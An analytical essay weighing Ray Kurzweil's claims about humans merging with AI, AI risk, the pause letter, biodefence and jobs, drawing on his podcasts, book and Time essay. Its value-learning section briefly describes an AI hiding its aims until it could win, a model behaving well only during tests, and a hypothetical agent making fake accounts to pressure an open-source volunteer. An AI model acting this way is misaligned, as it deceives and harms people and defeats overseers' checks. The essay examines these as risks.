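In EP 83, Kurzweil said that the biological brain would not grow while the computer part would, until most of a person's thinking took place in the computer. If the engineering works, the brain would supply about 0.1 percent of the total after a thousandfold expansion and one part in a million after a millionfold expansion.

Kurzweil's test of a successful merger is that people cannot tell whether an idea came from their brain or from the cloud. This is a weak test of identity, because an idea that a company or government inserted would also feel like the person's own. The test does capture that people already fail to notice where most of their thoughts come from, so an unnoticed external source would not feel strange.

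He explores this further in the book's third chapter with two thought experiments. In the first, a machine scans a person's brain and builds an exact electronic copy, which he calls You 2. The copy has all the person's memories and insists it is the same person. But the original is still there, and would hardly agree to be destroyed because a copy exists. In the second, surgeons replace the brain with electronic parts a little at a time. The person feels the same after each step, and no one seems to have died at any point. Yet the result is identical to You 2. Kurzweil concludes that the person survives the gradual change because the pattern of information continues, much as a body survives the constant replacement of its materials.

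Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind, objects to this kind of reasoning in *Artificial You* (2019). She argues that if a person is just a pattern, then the original and an exact copy are both that person, but two separate people cannot be the same person. Something besides the pattern must matter, and a person who enhances their brain without knowing what that something is could make a fatal mistake.

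This objection is strong against copying. It is weaker against gradual replacement, where there is only ever one candidate for being the original person, and weaker still against the cloud merger, which leaves the original brain in place. Someone who lost the connection would presumably still be there, with ordinary human intelligence, so it would be odd to say that the merger had killed them.

Kurzweil also wants the cloud to serve as a backup. In EP 83 he said that data centres keep many copies of everything, so a person's thinking would survive even if someone destroyed 90 percent of the cloud. He thought it would become very hard "to exit the world". This might be right for the part of the mind that runs continuously on several machines at once, but restoring the brain itself from a stored copy after death repeats the first thought experiment. Kurzweil can defend the merger by appealing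 to continuity, but a backup preserves the person only if the pattern alone is enough, which is the claim Schneider's objection challenges most strongly.

According to Ray Data Co, Hinton argued in EP 95 that brains are analog and fundamentally impossible to reproduce, which would rule out the backup. Kurzweil disagreed. A brain's connection strengths work only with that brain's particular cells, so a list of them would be of little use elsewhere, unlike the strengths in a digital network, which work equally well on any suitable computer. If Hinton is right, the biological part of a merged person dies with the body. Kurzweil could reply that this would be a small loss if the biological part did only 0.1 percent of the thinking. But that assumes each part's share of the computation measures how much of the person is in it, and there is no obvious reason to believe that.

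What the other 99.9 percent would be like depends on consciousness. Kurzweil says there is no scientific test for it, because no device can scan something and determine whether it is conscious. His mentor Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used to dismiss the subject as philosophy, but Kurzweil takes it more seriously. According to Ray Data Co, he said in EP 223 that he is haunted by the question "Why am I the person that I am?"

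His position is reasonable, but he doesn't always keep to it. In the same answer in EP 83, he said that more intelligent beings have more feelings, which nobody could confirm without the kind of test he rules out. Hinton avoids the problem by treating subjective experience as a way of describing what a system perceives, and he thinks chatbots already have it in that sense. The tests Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed in EP 223 check whether a language model detects interference with its own internal activity. The results would be interesting, but a system might monitor itself very well without feeling anything.

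Kurzweil promises that merging with machines will expand people's consciousness along with their intelligence, but there is no test for consciousness that could confirm this. A merged person would probably say that their consciousness had expanded, but their biological brain could produce that answer whether or not the cloud part felt anything. People would therefore have to decide whether to merge without knowing if they would gain a much richer inner life or only access to a very fast computer.

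### Smartphones and a divided humanity

Diamandis said in EP 125 that when he asks audiences whether they would connect their brains to the cloud, about 20 percent say yes. He thought this meant humanity would split into those who merged with machines and those who did not, and a listener also asked about this.

Kurzweil expects the advantages of merging with machines to win over doubters, as he says happened with smartphones. About 15 years earlier, he said, he had asked audiences whether they would carry such a device everywhere, and perhaps 80 percent said they would not. He put the number of people without one now at "approximately zero".

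The comparison shows that people are bad at predicting what they will adopt. A fifth of an audience is a fairly high figure for a technology that doesn't exist, and today's refusals are weak evidence of what people will want in 2040. But Kurzweil chose a technology that succeeded. Plenty of people who said they didn't want a 3D television or computerised glasses were right. His evidence for near-universal phone ownership also comes from the people who attend his lectures. In EP 83 he conceded that not everyone had internet access, but said he had seen a homeless man in San Francisco take out a phone.

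A phone's owner can also easily leave it at home for an afternoon, sell it, or replace it without seeing a doctor. Nanorobots in the brain would be a medical treatment for healthy people, who normally accept much less risk than patients do. John Hawkins, reviewing the book in *The many and the singularity*, criticizes its "blithe dismissal of people as a passive mass". That is a little harsh, since Kurzweil expects people to choose the merger, but he leaves little room for anyone who considers it carefully and still says no.

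Even if everyone eventually agreed to merge, differences in timing could divide people. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would grow about tenfold in five years, and someone who joined five years late would have been competing against people with that growing advantage. Late adopters could catch up at once by connecting to the latest system, as late buyers of smartphones did, but they might have lost their jobs by then. Many would merge because refusing could leave them without work. That would prevent a permanent split, but it would hardly be the free choice that the phone analogy suggests. When an audience member in EP 83 asked which technologies would reach working-class communities rather than just those with money and education, Kurzweil talked mostly about virtual reality.

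Kurzweil's own dates make the problem harder. On TWiT, the co-host Paris Martineau asked what would stop companies from replacing workers once AI could do almost everything better. "Because we're merging with AI," he replied. But he expects AGI by 2029 and the connection to the brain some time in the 2030s, so workers would compete with AI for several years before they could merge with it. He does expect governments to provide some income in the meantime, but that is a separate remedy that depends on politics.

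## Kurzweil's view of AI risk

When a listener in Calgary asked in EP 83 which threats people might be missing, Kurzweil said, "I am optimistic, but I'm also worried about it." His two examples were AI in the hands of a person or other entity that wants to control everyone else, and an engineered virus. Existing viruses tend either to spread easily or to kill, he said, but someone could design one that does both.

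He had sounded calmer about viruses three months earlier. At a Boston Children's Hospital event in December 2022, also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, a questioner asked whether the danger had grown since his 2005 book. He said he didn't think so, but gave no specific reason. His answer is surprising because he often describes how a computer sorted through billions of genetic sequences in two days to find a COVID vaccine, and the same sort of search could help someone who wanted to do harm.

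When Diamandis raised the 20 percent chance of disaster in EP 125, Kurzweil gave no number and compared AI to fire. Fire cooks food but also burns people, so they learn to keep their distance. He asked whether anyone would rather have the intelligence of a mouse, since mice never built atomic weapons. That is a fair reply to someone who wants no AI at all, but most people who worry about AI want to know how fast to build it and with what precautions.

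The moderator in Barcelona in March 2025 asked whether people would lose control of AI. Kurzweil replied that information was getting more positive, and that people get more powerful methods for dealing with problems as they create more of them. The first part doesn't answer the question, because an accurate AI can still be out of control. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2023, the interviewer asked twice how AI might take over, and Kurzweil instead talked about scams, false information and "bad players". In conversation, he mostly treats AI risk as the risk that bad people will misuse it.

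### The chapter on peril

The chapter on peril in his book covers nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI, according to a 2025 review from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. Kurzweil divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse and two kinds of misalignment. Misuse means the AI does what its operators want, which is to hurt someone. In outer misalignment, the programmers mean well but give the AI instructions that fail to capture what they want. In inner misalignment, the AI learns ways of reaching its goal that lead to behaviour nobody wanted.

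In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), an essay that *Time* adapted from the book, Kurzweil concedes more about AI risk than he does on the podcast. He accepts that people won't understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them, just as the best human Go player could not fully follow the reasoning of a far stronger program. He supports research on "eliciting latent knowledge", which tries to make an AI report everything relevant it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. He also expects military powers to race for superintelligence, which he says makes them more likely to neglect safety.

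Kurzweil's remedies are less specific than his list of dangers. He says the most important way to keep AI safe is to protect and improve human institutions, which is good advice for most other problems too. He also helped draw up the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference, and thinks they have already influenced governments and AI companies.

The Cato reviewer worries that Kurzweil's permissive attitude to innovation may be naive, that he overlooks governments as abusers of AI, and that he ignores the risk of an AI starting a nuclear war. The last two criticisms are slightly overstated. In Barcelona, Kurzweil mentioned superpowers controlling people, and his *Time* essay opens with an AI that has orders to stop a nuclear attack. He asks, but doesn't answer, how much discretion it should have, given that an AI capable of this could also go on the offensive.

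### The call for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kurzweil explained in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023) why he had not signed. He called the criterion "too vague to be practical". He argued that companies or countries that agreed to a pause might fall far behind those that refused, and that a pause would delay work on medicine, education and renewable energy. He preferred to address the signatories' concerns in "a more tailored way", but did not describe one.

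In Geneva he added that a pause would be "a very bad idea" because responsible companies need the most capable models to fight abuse. This reason is weaker than those in his letter. The proposal would have left GPT-4 in use, so companies could have kept using it against scammers who had smaller models. A six-month pause would have shortened the companies' lead, which is a real drawback but much smaller than he implied.

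Kurzweil's best argument is the coordination problem. According to a machine-written summary of Moonshots EP 96, panelist Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, similarly argued that fear of being beaten and greed for a trillion-dollar prize are too strong for anyone to slow down. This is a strong argument against a voluntary pause, but a weaker one against a pause that governments could verify and enforce, which Kurzweil did not discuss in the letter or in Geneva.

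### Four reasons for optimism

Why is he optimistic, given all this? He makes four claims, usually one or two at a time:

1. Past technologies have done more good than harm.
2. Defences improve along with threats.
3. AI models absorb human values from what people write.
4. AI will be part of people, so it will not be their opponent.

Kurzweil has a great deal of evidence for the claim about past technologies. His book has 50 graphs of things getting better. He often points out that life expectancy was 35 in 1800 and is now close to 80, and that Americans earn ten times as much as they did a century ago, after inflation.

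But these graphs track gradual change, and a catastrophe would not show up in them until it happened. His strongest example is nuclear weapons. Most people around him in his childhood thought nuclear war almost inevitable, and he credits human wisdom for the fact that it never came. Luck would explain it too. Suppose that the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since the Second World War:

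0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45

Humanity would still have had a 45 percent chance of getting through 80 years without such a war. So the record is good evidence against a very high annual risk, but it can't show that the risk was low enough to accept for centuries. The record also has a survivorship bias, because a war might have left nobody to draw the graphs.

The comparison with fire has the same weakness. People learned to handle fire through repeated accidents, each of which left plenty of people alive to learn from it. Learning from accidents works badly when the first one could kill everyone.

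Kurzweil's record still deserves some weight. People have often predicted ruin from new technologies and have usually been wrong, and biologists agreed on safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1975, before any disaster forced them to. He is also more careful than his graphs suggest. In Geneva he said that the Nazis might have won the war if they had made different decisions, and that "the future is not foretold", which is a reason not to put much trust in a trend line.

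### Can defences keep up?

Kurzweil complains that people imagine future threats but assume defenders will have only today's tools. This is a good point, and it may well be decisive in computer security, where a company that finds a flaw can send a fix to millions of machines within hours.

Biological threats are harder to counter because nobody can send a repair to millions of bodies. Kurzweil's book proposes a rapid-response system that would sequence a new virus in about a day and then quickly design a countermeasure. His favourite precedent is Moderna's COVID vaccine, which he says took two days to design. Testing it on people took another ten months, and an attacker doesn't need to run clinical trials. If infections double every four days, one case becomes about a million in 80 days (20 doublings), while most of the trial still remains.

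Kurzweil expects simulated patients to replace human volunteers, which would cut testing to days. But someone would still have to make and administer billions of doses. The best reply is probably that defenders can prepare much of their response in advance. Masks and air filters, for example, help against an airborne virus whatever its genetic sequence. However, governments have to pay for them before an attack, and cheaper computation won't make them do that.

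His plan for nanotechnology also has a timing problem. He wants protective nanorobots, known as "blue goo", to act as an immune system against "grey goo", robots that copy themselves out of control. The Cato reviewer notes that the blue goo has to be in place worldwide before the grey goo starts to spread.

Tristan Harris pressed both points on the EP 96 panel. According to the summary of the Moonshots episode, he said that the same AI model that teaches biology also explains how to make a bioweapon, so nobody can have the benefits without the dangers. Kurzweil agrees, and observes in the *Time* essay that a drone delivering medicine to a hospital could later carry a bomb to it. But Harris thinks AI threats have more computing power behind them than society's defences do, while Kurzweil expects the defences to keep pace. Which of them is right surely depends on the kind of attack.

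Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is that it gives people great power and makes dangerous technologies easier to build, whether or not an AI ever escapes control. If he is right, even a perfectly obedient AI could be disastrous when used by people who intend harm.

In EP 95 of Moonshots, Hinton firmly opposed releasing the weights of large models, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because anyone who has them can retrain the model. According to a machine-written summary of the episode, he estimated that retraining one for harmful purposes would cost about $1 million, which a criminal organisation could afford. He also rejected the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, that the good side will always have more resources. Another summary of the debate includes a comparison with atomic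 bombs but doesn't attribute it to anyone.

Kurzweil was more neutral about open models in that debate. In Geneva he had said there was "no way out" of the dilemma that open models reach bad actors but also keep large companies from holding too much power. His aims conflict, because he wants responsible companies to have the most capable AI so that they can fight abuse, and he also wants AI's powers "broadly distributed". Companies could serve both aims to some extent by selling everyone access to models whose weights they keep private, but they would then hold much of the power he wants to spread.

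### Learning values from what people write

In EP 83, a listener asked how people could hold AI accountable once they no longer understood its decisions. Kurzweil replied that he can't always account for what other people do either. He tries to spend time with people whose aims he understands, and he wants machines to learn good values in the same way. He said of language models, "I think we are actually sharing our values with them."

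The *Time* essay also argues that developers have strong reasons to make AI beneficial, because people will create it to solve real problems and each step towards superintelligence has to find buyers. But buyers notice harm to themselves much sooner than harm to strangers, so the market gives developers less reason to prevent harm to strangers.

An AI can also know a value without acting on it. A model that learns from human writing can describe both kindness and fraud, and its further training has to determine which one guides its behaviour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI, argues that an AI could harm people without hating them if its goals left them out, because people and the things they depend on are made of useful material. MIRI adds that such an AI would hide its real aims until it was almost certain to win. This theory is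 hard to test because a patient, dangerous AI would behave like a safe one for as long as anyone was watching.

The gap can appear without any such long-term plot. In EP 83, for example, Kurzweil recalled a language model that, when the subject was suicide, answered that maybe the person should try it. The model had probably learned that this was a terrible thing to say, since people have written a great deal about preventing suicide, but it gave that answer anyway.

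An AI that acts on its own could do more damage. Suppose a company tells one to get its code accepted into a public software project, and it creates fake accounts to pressure the volunteer in charge. The same AI might say, if asked, that deceiving people is wrong. The market wouldn't help much here, since the volunteer is not the customer.

Kurzweil would probably reply that developers notice problems and reduce them, as he says they have done with hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. In Geneva he said the suicide answer had happened once and not again. But developers can only correct behaviour they see, and a model that recognised a test might behave well only during the test. His examples support a more modest claim than his own. They suggest that developers can teach models to act on human values if they work at it and keep checking.

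Kurzweil may also overestimate how much safety work is being done. In Geneva he said, without giving a source, that large AI companies put "more than half" of their effort into safety. He was counting work to prevent hallucinations and socially inappropriate remarks, which companies would want to do anyway to sell a decent product. This work doesn't show whether a model would deceive a stranger to finish a job.

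### Sixteen years before the merger

Kurzweil's favourite reply to people who fear AI is that it is not "an alien invasion of intelligent machines coming from Mars". He argues that people make AI, already extend their minds with it through their phones, and will eventually merge with it.

By Kurzweil's own dates, the protection from merging with AI arrives late. For the 16 years from 2029 to 2045, AI would be at least as capable as people but not yet fully part of them. According to the jacket of his book, AI becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, and people can connect their brains directly to it by 2045. The timeline in the *Time* essay is more favourable, with the first brain connections in the 2030s and mostly non-biological thinking by the end of that decade. Even on that timeline, people would spend several years alongside a separate AI that was smarter than they were, and the merger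 couldn't protect them during those years.

This looks like the biggest weakness in his argument, because those are also the years in which he expects AI to improve itself and military powers to race for it. He came close to admitting the problem at the Boston event, where he said that AI would go far beyond human abilities if it were separate from people, "so we really have to merge" with it. That is a reason to want the merger, but it also describes the 2030s, when AI would still be largely separate from people.

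Hinton doubted that AI would have any incentive to merge with people, and he thought the film *Her*, in which the AIs get bored with humans and leave, was a realistic scenario. Kurzweil could answer that AI needs no incentive because engineers will build the connection to it. This answer works if people are still in charge when the connection is ready. It therefore assumes that the dangerous years have gone well, but the merger was supposed to be the reason to expect that they would.

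If they do go well, Kurzweil expects people's thoughts to run largely on non-biological systems. In the essay he asks where human decision-making will be then, and concludes that the line between humans and AI is too unstable to rely on for safety. He recommends making AI systems safe and aligned with human well-being instead. This is sensible, but it undercuts his reassurance on the podcast. If most of a person's thinking happens in a data centre, that person is only as trustworthy as the software there, so merging with a misaligned AI would be worse than owning one.

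People who merged with machines also might not get along, since every war so far has been fought between humans. A millionfold increase in intelligence would make someone who wanted to release a virus better at designing one.

A weaker version of Kurzweil's claim holds up. Ordinary AI tools already help people check facts, find flaws in software and supervise other AI systems. People can use these tools to stay in control for longer, without brain implants and without waiting until 2045.

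### Jobs

Kurzweil also expects AI to disrupt work in the years before the merger. He told Diamandis in EP 125 that 80 percent of people worked in food production 200 years ago and 2 percent do now, yet more people have jobs. He expects new kinds of work that nobody can imagine today, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) in the 2030s.

Farming's share of employment fell from 80 to 2 percent over 200 years, or about 0.4 percentage points a year, which was slow enough for many farmers to finish their careers while their children took factory jobs. According to the Cato review, Kurzweil cites a 2023 report in which McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate tasks that take up 63 percent of working time in developed economies. He thinks half of that change could happen by 2030, which would be about 4.5 points a year, more than ten times as fast as the decline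 in farming. If it took until 2045, McKinsey's own date for the halfway point, it would still be between three and four times as fast.

Kurzweil acknowledges that AI displaces jobs faster than earlier technologies did. In Geneva he said that the railways took decades to displace jobs and that such changes now happen "in a matter of months". He less often mentions that displaced farm workers moved into jobs that no machine could do, whereas AGI as he defines it could do the new jobs too. A basic income would pay for food and rent in the meantime, if governments introduced it before the jobs disappeared. When Diamandis asked about taxing robots to fund it, Kurzweil said people had different ideas, "but we'll figure that out".
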